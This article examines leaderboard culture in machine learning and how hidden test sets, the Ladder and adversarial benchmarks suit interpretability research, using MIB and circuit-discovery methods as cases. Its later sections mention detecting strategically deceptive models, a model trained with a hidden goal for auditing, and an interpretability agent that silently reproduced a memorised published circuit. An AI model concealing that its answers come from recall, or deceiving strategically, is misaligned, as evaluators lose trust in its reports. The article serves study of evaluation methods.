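# Remedies for leaderboard culture in machine learning and how well they fit interpretability

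## What is leaderboard culture, and why is interpretability exposed to it?

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring answers. A leaderboard is a public ranking of the systems that different teams have run on the same benchmark. Benchmarks and leaderboards have organised much of the field since the early 2010s, when an annual contest built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed how quickly a shared score could separate methods that worked from those that only sounded good. Shared scores make rival systems comparable and let a newcomer demonstrate a better idea without having to persuade anyone first.

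Leaderboard culture is research organised around getting the top score, often while neglecting to understand why a method works. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues objected that AI researchers treat a handful of influential benchmarks as milestones towards general, flexible AI, which the scores don't justify. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky argued instead, in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), that leaderboards in language processing had made models more accurate while sacrificing fairness, efficiency and robustness. When a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy alone, a model that gains half a point moves up even if it costs ten times as much to run.

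An example from language processing shows how badly a good score can mislead. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a system a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly"), a reason ("People can choose not to use Google") and two candidate assumptions, only one of which makes the reason support the claim. Here the right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reached 77% on this task, three points below the average for people without training in it. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then trained and tested BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason. It still reached 71%, because it could use cues in their wording. For instance, when only one of the two assumptions contained "not",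 picking that one was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, which made such cues useless. BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Four ways a top score misleads

Several different things can go wrong between a high score and a real advance, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

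*Adaptive overfitting* occurs when researchers keep tuning their methods to a reused test set, which pushes scores above what the same methods would achieve on fresh data. It can happen without anyone cheating. If a thousand people submit coin-flip guesses to a test of a thousand yes-or-no questions, the luckiest will score about 55%. If everyone then copies the winner and keeps any small changes that raise the score, scores will continue to rise without any real progress.

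Gains can also come from *weak baselines or extra tuning*. A baseline is the simpler or older method, or the random control, that a new method has to beat. If researchers spend months tuning their own method but run the baseline on its default settings, the table shows an improvement that comes from the tuning.

Score differences can also be *noise*. BERT's 77% was the best of 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The median was 71%, and the average was 67%, lowered by five runs that failed to train. The previous best system also averaged 71%. Comparing BERT's best run with that average suggests a six-point advance, but typical runs of the two systems scored about the same. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty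 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Finally, a score may lack *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure. Reasoning, for example, can't be measured directly, so designers pick a task to stand in for it, such as grade-school word problems, and a metric, such as the share of answers that match exactly. Either choice can be a poor one. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for candidates without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 53% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that the systematic lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. That goes somewhat further than the review does, since a benchmark without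 evidence of validity may still be valid.

The argument task failed because it had poor construct validity. A hidden test set would not have fixed this, because BERT scored its 77% on items that were already outside its training data but came from the same pool and contained the same kinds of cue.

### What interpretability researchers produce

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Its mechanistic branch tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the description. It criticizes the field for often skipping the last step and presenting hypotheses as conclusions.

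A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and their connections (usually called edges) that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

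Researchers interfere with a component to find out what it contributes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the example of a model that reads "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with "are". Researchers first run the model on "The key on the cabinet", where "is" would be correct, and store all the activations. They then run it on the original sentence, but replace one attention head's output with the value stored from the first run. If the preference for "are" collapses, that head was carrying information about whether the subject is plural. If nothing changes, the head probably played no part, though networks sometimes compensate for a damaged component, so a null result is weaker evidence than it looks. This operation is *activation replacement*, also called patching, ablation or an interchange intervention, depending partly on whether the new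 value is zero, an average or, as here, the component's value on another input.

The same operation yields the standard score for a whole circuit. Keep the circuit running on the original sentence, replace everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Faithfulness* expresses the result as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully replaced score) / (full model score − fully replaced score)

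The score can be any measure of the behaviour, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Suppose the full model scores 0.6, the model with every activation replaced scores −0.5, and the circuit scores 0.38. The circuit then scores 0.88 above the model with every activation replaced, and the full model scores 1.1 above it, so the circuit recovers 0.88/1.1, or 80%, of the behaviour. A ratio of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model. The ratio can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of performance with only 1 or 2% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 32,491 edges.

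The ratio is less solid than it looks. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seemingly trivial changes in how one replaces activations can change the score a great deal. They concluded that published scores reflect researchers' choices as well as the circuits. Part of the reason is that the choice of replacement affects what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second input swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to rank the right name above a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

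A *circuit discovery method* is an algorithm that scores components or edges and keeps those it judges to belong to the circuit. Three of them recur in the literature:

- ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the model's output. It replaces the activation on one edge at a time and discards the edge for good if the model's predictions barely move.
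- EAP (edge attribution patching), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effect of every such replacement at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to small changes there. This takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many edges there are.
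- EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, corrects for places where the gradient is flat although a full replacement would matter. It averages the gradient over several steps (they used five) between the two inputs.

In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for this task, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

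Single neurons are the obvious units for a circuit but poor ones, because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for *features*, directions in activation space that each stand for one concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its designers usually judge it by how closely the sum matches the original and how few directions it uses. An SAE is one kind of *featurizer*, which is any map from an activation vector to new coordinates in which single concepts might show up.

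A *probe* starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher labels sentences accordingly, then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that this does not show the network uses it. A probe can succeed even on activations that have no causal link to the output.

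Researchers then describe in words what a part does, often based on the inputs that activate it most. These descriptions can be misleading. Sharkey and colleagues recount a study in which people assigned very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from.

### No answer key

If a classifier labels a photograph "cat", anyone can check the label by looking at the photograph. An explanation of a network can't be checked this way, because nobody has the correct circuit of a trained language model. Developers design the training process, but the mechanism comes from training, so no engineer ever wrote it down. This is the most important difference to consider when applying remedies from the rest of machine learning to interpretability, since nearly all of them depend on someone having the right answers.

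Researchers have instead used circuits that people worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC recovered them, and Syed and colleagues scored EAP in the same way. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that these circuits contain mistakes and that none exists for a behaviour nobody yet understands, which is presumably where an automatic method would be most useful. In their tests, EAP recovered the human-made circuits better than ACDC on average, but its estimates agreed poorly with exact replacement on the one task where they compared the two (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Rough estimates may be good enough to pick out important edges, or agreement with the human-made circuits may be a poor guide to which edges matter, and the recovery score cannot show which explanation is right.

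Hanna and colleagues also found that EAP's circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits but were less faithful than those from EAP-IG, so they recommended measuring faithfulness directly. The main appeal of this is that it needs no answer key. But faithfulness compares only outputs, so a circuit can reproduce the model's output even when the researchers' explanation of the circuit is wrong. A good average can also hide a bad fit. Miller and colleagues found circuits that matched the model well across a whole dataset but poorly on individual sentences. Another option is to build a network around a known mechanism and test whether a method finds it, which restores the answer key but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

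Interpretability is vulnerable to all four failures. Researchers keep reusing a few tasks on a few small models, most often indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which invites overfitting. Sharkey and colleagues report that fair comparisons with relevant baselines, on tasks that aren't cherry-picked, remain relatively uncommon. Faithfulness scores vary with experimental details that papers may treat as minor, so a small lead may be little evidence that one method is better. Construct validity is the most serious problem. Niven and Kao could expose it on the argument task because they knew the right answer to every altered item, but researchers who doubt a faithfulness score have no comparable answers to check it against.

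### Should interpretability have leaderboards?

Mueller and colleagues built MIB because each paper used its own tasks and metrics, so they could not tell whether newer methods improved on older ones. Some researchers even used "faithfulness" to mean how well a circuit helps the model do a task, while others used it to find every component with an effect, including those that hurt performance. MIB tests methods on common data with common definitions and ranks them on two public leaderboards, so inventors no longer choose how their own methods are judged. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this is not neutral, writing that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Their claim is that locating mechanisms precisely, and confirming the result by intervention, is important to much of the field. The first results separated the methods clearly, which they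 take as evidence of real progress. Clear separation is a good sign in a benchmark, but it shows only that the methods differ on the metric.

The opposing view is that a leaderboard cannot measure how well researchers understand a network. Capabilities research has a public number tied to the truth, which almost no other science has. Bad ideas score badly and are dropped, so researchers can work fast, with weak statistics, and still produce something useful. Interpretability researchers who adopt the same loose habits have no such number to filter out their bad ideas. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, attracted great enthusiasm before follow-up work showed that some of them did not depend on the model at all. On this view, SAEs and the labelling of single neurons went through similar cycles, though this is harsh on SAEs, which still have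 their uses.

In a well-known warning from outside the field, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience in 2017 to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but missed how the chip processes information. Sceptics of leaderboards conclude that interpretability researchers have to build their own safeguards, by asking before they publish where they might be fooling themselves and which experiment would reveal it. A natural response is to test methods on networks with known mechanisms. The sceptics welcome such networks but don't think they make a leaderboard safe, because a network trained realistically may not have learned the intended algorithm, and one forced to use that algorithm may no longer resemble an ordinary model.

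The disagreement is partly about how people behave. Common data and properly run baselines would help even if nobody ever found out which circuits are correct, and a shared benchmark is probably the quickest way to get both. But a benchmark cannot establish that the top-ranked circuit is the right one, and people can easily forget this when they see a public ranking.

Some researchers have changed how they measure progress. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that are supposed to track a larger goal, such as catching deception in future models. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of directions. Reconstruction improved,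 but the team could not say what the improvement meant or how much error was too much. It learned more from tests with a practical outcome. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly didn't. SAEs did prove useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for.

A proxy task can still be about understanding. In one experiment the team cites, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find out what it was. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic objected to the team's broader approach, arguing that planning research around its expected payoff steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that led to the largest discoveries. The critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have justified their work that way. The team conceded that this might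 be true, but thought researchers probably already favour curiosity-driven work too much.

A proxy task is also a benchmark, so it can fail in the same ways. Google DeepMind's researchers give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model that openly writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The researchers advise others to regularly try to break their own proxies, test them on different data, and replace any that have stopped tracking the goal. They leave open who should try to break the proxies, and how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal when the goal concerns models that do not exist yet.

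## Do hidden test sets stop interpretability methods from overfitting their benchmarks?

A private test set is evaluation data that a method's developers never see. They submit their method's output, and the organisers run the test and return a score. A private test set is the standard defence against adaptive overfitting, and MIB has one. It protects against that failure, but interpretability benchmarks have other weaknesses that it doesn't address.

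### Why reusing a test set biases it

Imagine a researcher who settles on k classifiers in advance and scores them all on the same n randomly chosen test examples. The probability that at least one score differs from that classifier's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) begins with this standard bound, under which the margin of error grows slowly with the number of classifiers. With 1,000 examples, a single score will be within 4.3 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. The equivalent margin is 7.3 points for a thousand classifiers at once and 9.4 for a million.

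The bound holds only if researchers choose all the classifiers before seeing any scores. In practice, they use each score to design the next classifier, which therefore carries a little information about the test set. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. The attacker submits random guesses to a yes-or-no test, keeps every submission that scores above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among those kept. Each kept submission does only slightly better than chance on the test, but the vote combines these small advantages. In the earlier example of a thousand coin-flip guessers and a thousand questions, where the luckiest guesser scores about 55%, the majority vote would score about 71%, but it would still score 50% on any other questions. The inflation grows roughly with √(k/n), compared with √(log k/n) for classifiers chosen in advance.

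Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what a team learns from each score. If a submission beats the team's previous best score by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. Most of the attacker's random guesses therefore return the same number, so the attacker can't tell which ones scored above 50%.

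The proof works by counting. If scores run from 0 to 1 and each improvement must exceed a margin η, a team can improve at most about 1/η times. That leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback, and so relatively few classifiers the team could submit. The bound for classifiers chosen in advance then covers all of them at once. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the team follows. However, a team that makes a real improvement smaller than the margin isn't told about it. People can also get around the Ladder by opening more accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed to keep the error down grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

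### How much overfitting actually happens

Blum and Hardt also ran a version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The rankings barely changed, because little overfitting had occurred under Kaggle's ordinary rules. Blum and Hardt suggest this may be because people who use a test set only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best are already more or less following the Ladder.

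Larger studies have mostly agreed. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, by repeating the original procedures. The models kept nearly the same order on the new sets, although accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) recounts. If the top scores had come from years of tuning to the old test sets, the leading models would probably have lost their lead on the new ones. Most of the drop more likely came from slight differences between the new images and the old ones.

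Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because each competition's public leaderboard and final ranking use separate parts of the same test set. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred competitions in 2019 and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) states this finding only for classification competitions. An earlier paper, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), reported frequent, significant overfitting to Kaggle's reused test sets, but it deserves less weight because it relied on individual contests and forum discussions rather than a systematic study.

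Fregonara and colleagues deliberately overfitted to test sets. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), then compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised scores by less than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small dataset for detecting paraphrases. The top model was the same either way on all five benchmarks.

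This is fairly reassuring, but Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that 30 random tries are much less likely to cause overfitting than a whole field adapting to a test set for years. Their result on MRPC is also a warning for interpretability, where some test sets are much smaller.

### Private testing can go wrong too

Hiding the test data does not make a leaderboard reliable if submitters can test privately and choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, has no fixed test set to memorise, because users write their own prompts and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4.

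To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that may combine luck with real differences. A simulation also showed a benefit, but the paper is inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

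Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and their affiliation doesn't change the statistical problem. They recommend setting a public limit on the number of private versions and permanently publishing every score. Any leaderboard with a hidden test set, including one for interpretability, could adopt both rules.

### What MIB hides

MIB has one leaderboard for circuits and another for causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model supposedly computes on its way to an answer. Both use four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, which is nearly 70 times the size of GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that interpretability researchers had studied heavily and two that they had mostly ignored, because repeatedly studying the same tasks can produce methods that work only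 on those tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Training items | Public test items | Private test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Name the person who receives something | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | Add numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Subtract numbers of up to two digits | 17,400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter for a colour that the question has already stated | 110 | 50 | 50 |
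| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easy | Answer grade-school science questions | 2,251 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, hard | Answer harder questions of the same kind | 1,119 | 586 | 586 |

The variable leaderboard adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. MIB leaves out pairs of models and tasks where the model can't do the task, since there would be no successful mechanism to find. GPT-2 Small, for instance, gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right.

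Researchers look for circuits on the training items, tune their methods on separate validation items and try them out on the public test. For the circuit leaderboard, they then upload either an importance score for every component or edge, or nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges to 50%. For the variable leaderboard, they upload a trained featurizer, its inverse map back to activations, and the coordinates and text positions to use. The organisers run these submissions on the private items. In the private version of the indirect object task, both the names and the objects are new, so a circuit that only handles the names in the training sentences would do badly.

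However, the models and tasks remain public. A team can adjust its discovery method until it finds a faithful circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, and that circuit will probably work on the private sentences as well, because the network handles them in the same way. A good private score then shows that the circuit works on new sentences, but it gives other researchers little reason to expect the method to work on a new task or model, which is what most of them would want to know. To test that, the organisers would have to hide whole tasks or models. MIB's two less-studied tasks help for now, but they are also public, and people will tune to them.

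### How MIB scores a circuit

A faithfulness score depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows, and MIB removes that choice by scoring circuits of many sizes. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues define two scores:

CPR = the integral of f(k) from k = 0 to 1

CMD = the integral of |1 − f(k)| from k = 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, so zero is best. In practice, MIB computes faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and joins the points with straight lines.

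Suppose one method's faithfulness rises steadily to 1 as the circuit grows to 20% of the edges and then stays there, giving a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0.10. Another method adds the components that work against the right answer last, so its faithfulness rises to 1.5 at 20% of the edges and then falls gradually to 1. Its CPR is better, at 1.15, so someone who wants to know what helps the model succeed would prefer it. But its CMD is worse, at 0.28, so someone who wants the whole algorithm would prefer the first method.

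Both scores give large circuits most of the weight. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the size Hanna and colleagues were looking for, make up only 2% of the range. Half of the range consists of circuits that keep more than half of the model, and few people would call such a circuit an explanation. A CMD close to zero requires good small circuits, but a middling score is weak evidence about them.

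EAP-IG did best on average on the public test. Its CMD for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small was 0.03, against 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. EAP-IG approximates an exact procedure that replaces the activation on every edge in turn. On the same task, the exact procedure scored 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but, surprisingly, 0.49 in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this procedure because it is so slow. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

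The benchmark's own first baselines mostly had similar public and private scores. The clearest exception was Llama on the hard science questions, where EAP-IG's CPR fell from 0.98 in public to 0.31 in private. All four versions of EAP and EAP-IG fell sharply there, which suggests a difference in the data or the evaluation rather than one overfitted method. These baselines were also run before other teams could tune anything to the public items. Since their scores mostly matched, overfitting would be a more plausible explanation if later methods did much better in public than in private.

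### How MIB scores a variable

The variable leaderboard tests whether part of a network plays its hypothesised role in an algorithm. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25, because the ones digits add up to 12, and 0 in 30 + 47. If the algorithm used the carry from 30 + 47 when adding 17 + 25, it would output 32 instead of 42. Researchers run the network on 17 + 25, replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, and check whether the network also outputs 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

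The best baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from random directions in activation space and trains them to make the swaps work. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. None of the methods found convincing evidence of a carry variable. In Gemma they did no better than chance, and the best result in Llama was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no separate carry variable, or may store it in a form that linear directions can't capture.

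The small test sets make scores imprecise. If a featurizer succeeds on 90% of 50 private multiple-choice items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about 4 points, which gives a 95% range of about 82% to 98%. MIB averages over several kinds of swap and several layers, but they all reuse the same questions, so the average is less precise than it would be if each swap used different questions.

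Keeping a test set secret doesn't stop a method from topping the leaderboard by luck. If 20 equally good featurizers each had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the luckiest would score 96% or more about nine times in ten. Its designers would take first place without having seen any of the private items. More questions would reduce the effect of luck, and MIB's colour questions follow a template, so writing several hundred more should be easy. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into validation data after a round of competition.

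### The 2025 shared task

The first organised competition on MIB was a shared task at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only three teams entered methods for finding circuits, eight in total, and only one team entered featurizers, two in total.

Two of the circuit teams did well by refining existing methods. Yaniv Nikankin's team noticed that EAP-IG may rate the same edge as helpful on some sentences and harmful on others. The team resampled the training data many times and discarded edges whose sign kept changing. It also controlled the mix of helpful and harmful edges and used an optimisation program to assemble the circuit. Philipp Mondorf's team averaged the edge scores from several discovery methods. The third team, led by Nicolò Brunello, scored whole paths from input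 to output. That method did well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small (a CPR of 2.24) but badly in Qwen (0.35).

Mondorf's team had the highest CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, at 2.43. The published table gives 2.30 for the strongest baseline, exact replacement of each edge. But the table's baseline figures match the public scores in the original MIB paper, while the teams' figures come from the private test. Exact replacement scored 2.39 in Mueller and colleagues' private results, which cuts the lead from 0.13 to 0.04. Its private CMD score was 0.01, slightly better than the best entries' 0.02.

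Gains elsewhere were uneven. Nikankin's team raised CPR on indirect objects in Llama to 2.39, from about 2.0 for EAP-IG. But its CMD on multiple choice in the same model was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 that plain EAP achieved on the public items. Many combinations of model and task have no entry, possibly because teams ran short of time or computing power. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric.

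The organisers kept the leaderboard open when they published these results in November 2025. Ten methods are far too few to have caused the adaptive overfitting that can build up on a private set over years. For now, patchy coverage and small margins are more pressing problems.

### Featurizers that may supply the answer themselves

The featurizers showed larger gains. Both extended DAS with nonlinear functions. On RAVEL in Llama, both averaged 70% across layers for a city's country, compared with 58% for DAS. With about 1,000 test items, a 12-point gap is too large to be luck. On multiple choice, with only 50 items, most of the gains were between 1 and 4 points, well within the noise.

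Even a large gain on hidden data doesn't show that the variable is in the model. Arad and colleagues raise this concern about their own best entries. They cite Denis Sutter and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that nonlinear featurizers are flexible enough to locate potentially any feature, including ones the model does not have.

This could happen when a network adds numbers, for example. Suppose the network stores the digits 7 and 5 but never separately computes whether they add up to 10 or more. A sufficiently flexible featurizer could take both digits, calculate the carry and store it in one of its coordinates. When researchers swap that coordinate, the inverse map could write back whatever activations make the network answer 32. The swap would work as predicted, and the researchers would conclude that they had found the network's carry variable, although the featurizer had calculated the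 carry.

New test items would not expose this. The featurizer has learned how to carry rather than memorised the training sums, so it works just as well on sums it hasn't seen. Private test data catches methods whose success does not generalise, but here the success generalises and the interpretation is still wrong. This is a failure of construct validity, much like when a probe finds information the network never uses.

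The shared task's results don't show whether this occurred. One entry trained its featurizer with an extra MLP, while the other used a simple nonlinear squashing function. They scored about the same, which suggests that the MLP's extra flexibility didn't produce most of the gain. But both are more flexible than ordinary DAS, so comparing them can't rule out the problem in either. A useful control would be to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights. If it still found the variable, that would be good reason to think the featurizer had supplied it.

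### Agents that remember the published answer

Secrecy matters much more when a language model does the interpreting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025. They gave it the components of a circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments such as activation replacement, and revised them, making about 14 tool calls per component. Another language model, GPT-5, then judged whether the agent's explanations matched those in published papers on six circuits.

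The agent did fairly well. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit, with no experiments, Claude listed individual attention heads by layer and number, and the role the original researchers had assigned to each. Claude showed no direct recall on an entity-tracking task, where a model must track which object is in which box, but it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

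Claude could recite the published circuit for the indirect object task, but this would have been easy to miss. It never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and they contained mistakes. A reader would probably have taken them for the work of a competent but imperfect researcher.

Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to find out how much it relied on them. Performance dropped sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't account for the agent's success. Below that level, performance hardly changed. The agent may have recovered the real pattern from the noisy results or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish the two. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one go did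 about as well as the agent. This would be expected if success depended largely on memory or good guessing, although the fixed results may also have been informative enough.

New test sentences, like those in MIB's private set, would not prevent this, because the published answer would still be the same heads in GPT-2 Small. To hide the explanation itself, the organisers would have to analyse a circuit that nobody has written about and keep the findings secret. This takes expert time and stops working once somebody publishes the answer and it enters the training data of later models. Mixing in scrambled results takes less work, and evaluators could also ask a model what it already knows before they let it run experiments.

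Hidden answers must also be correct, and Haklay and colleagues found reason to doubt some of the published ones. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token (a word or part of a word). On 150 ordinary text samples, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head more accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published description.

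Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a score that needs no published explanation. They swapped weights between pairs of attention heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two heads that do the same job should make little difference, so a good analysis should group them together. They scored each grouping by how much closer heads were, by this measure, to their own group than to other groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, the human researchers' groups scored 0.21, random groups averaged −0.28, and the agent's averaged 0.03. An agent can't score well by reciting a paper's descriptions, though it could still recite the paper's groups. The score also doesn't test the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and be wrong about what every group does.

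## Could adversarial benchmarks that keep changing work for interpretability?

Even a secret test loses value once people have adapted to it or somebody has published the answers. One response is to keep replacing the questions. In each round of a *dynamic adversarial benchmark*, people add cases that defeat the current best systems. Researchers in natural language processing have tried this on a large scale, with mixed results. Interpretability researchers have so far tried only parts of it.

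### How the loop works

The best-known example concerns natural language inference. A system reads a passage and a second sentence, called the hypothesis. It then decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). By 2019, models scored above 90% on a standard test of this skill, partly by exploiting the kind of wording cues that Niven and Kao found in the argument task. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a harder test by paying people to trick the models. Each round had four steps:

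1. A writer receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might fool the current model.
2. The model classifies the hypothesis immediately. If it gets the label right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it gets the label wrong, the writer explains why it might have failed.
3. Two other people check the label of each hypothesis that fooled the model. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie, and the researchers discard examples that remain in dispute.
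4. The researchers add the new examples to the training data, set some of the verified ones aside as a test, and train a stronger model for the next round.

In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
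|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | A group of RoBERTa models | A stronger group of RoBERTa models |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Share of hypotheses that fooled the model, after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| BERT's accuracy before training on any round | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
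| BERT's accuracy after training on all three | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

RoBERTa is a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The models became harder to fool. The share rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia alone it fell again, to 6.9%. BERT scores 0% in round 1, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the test contains only examples that BERT got wrong.

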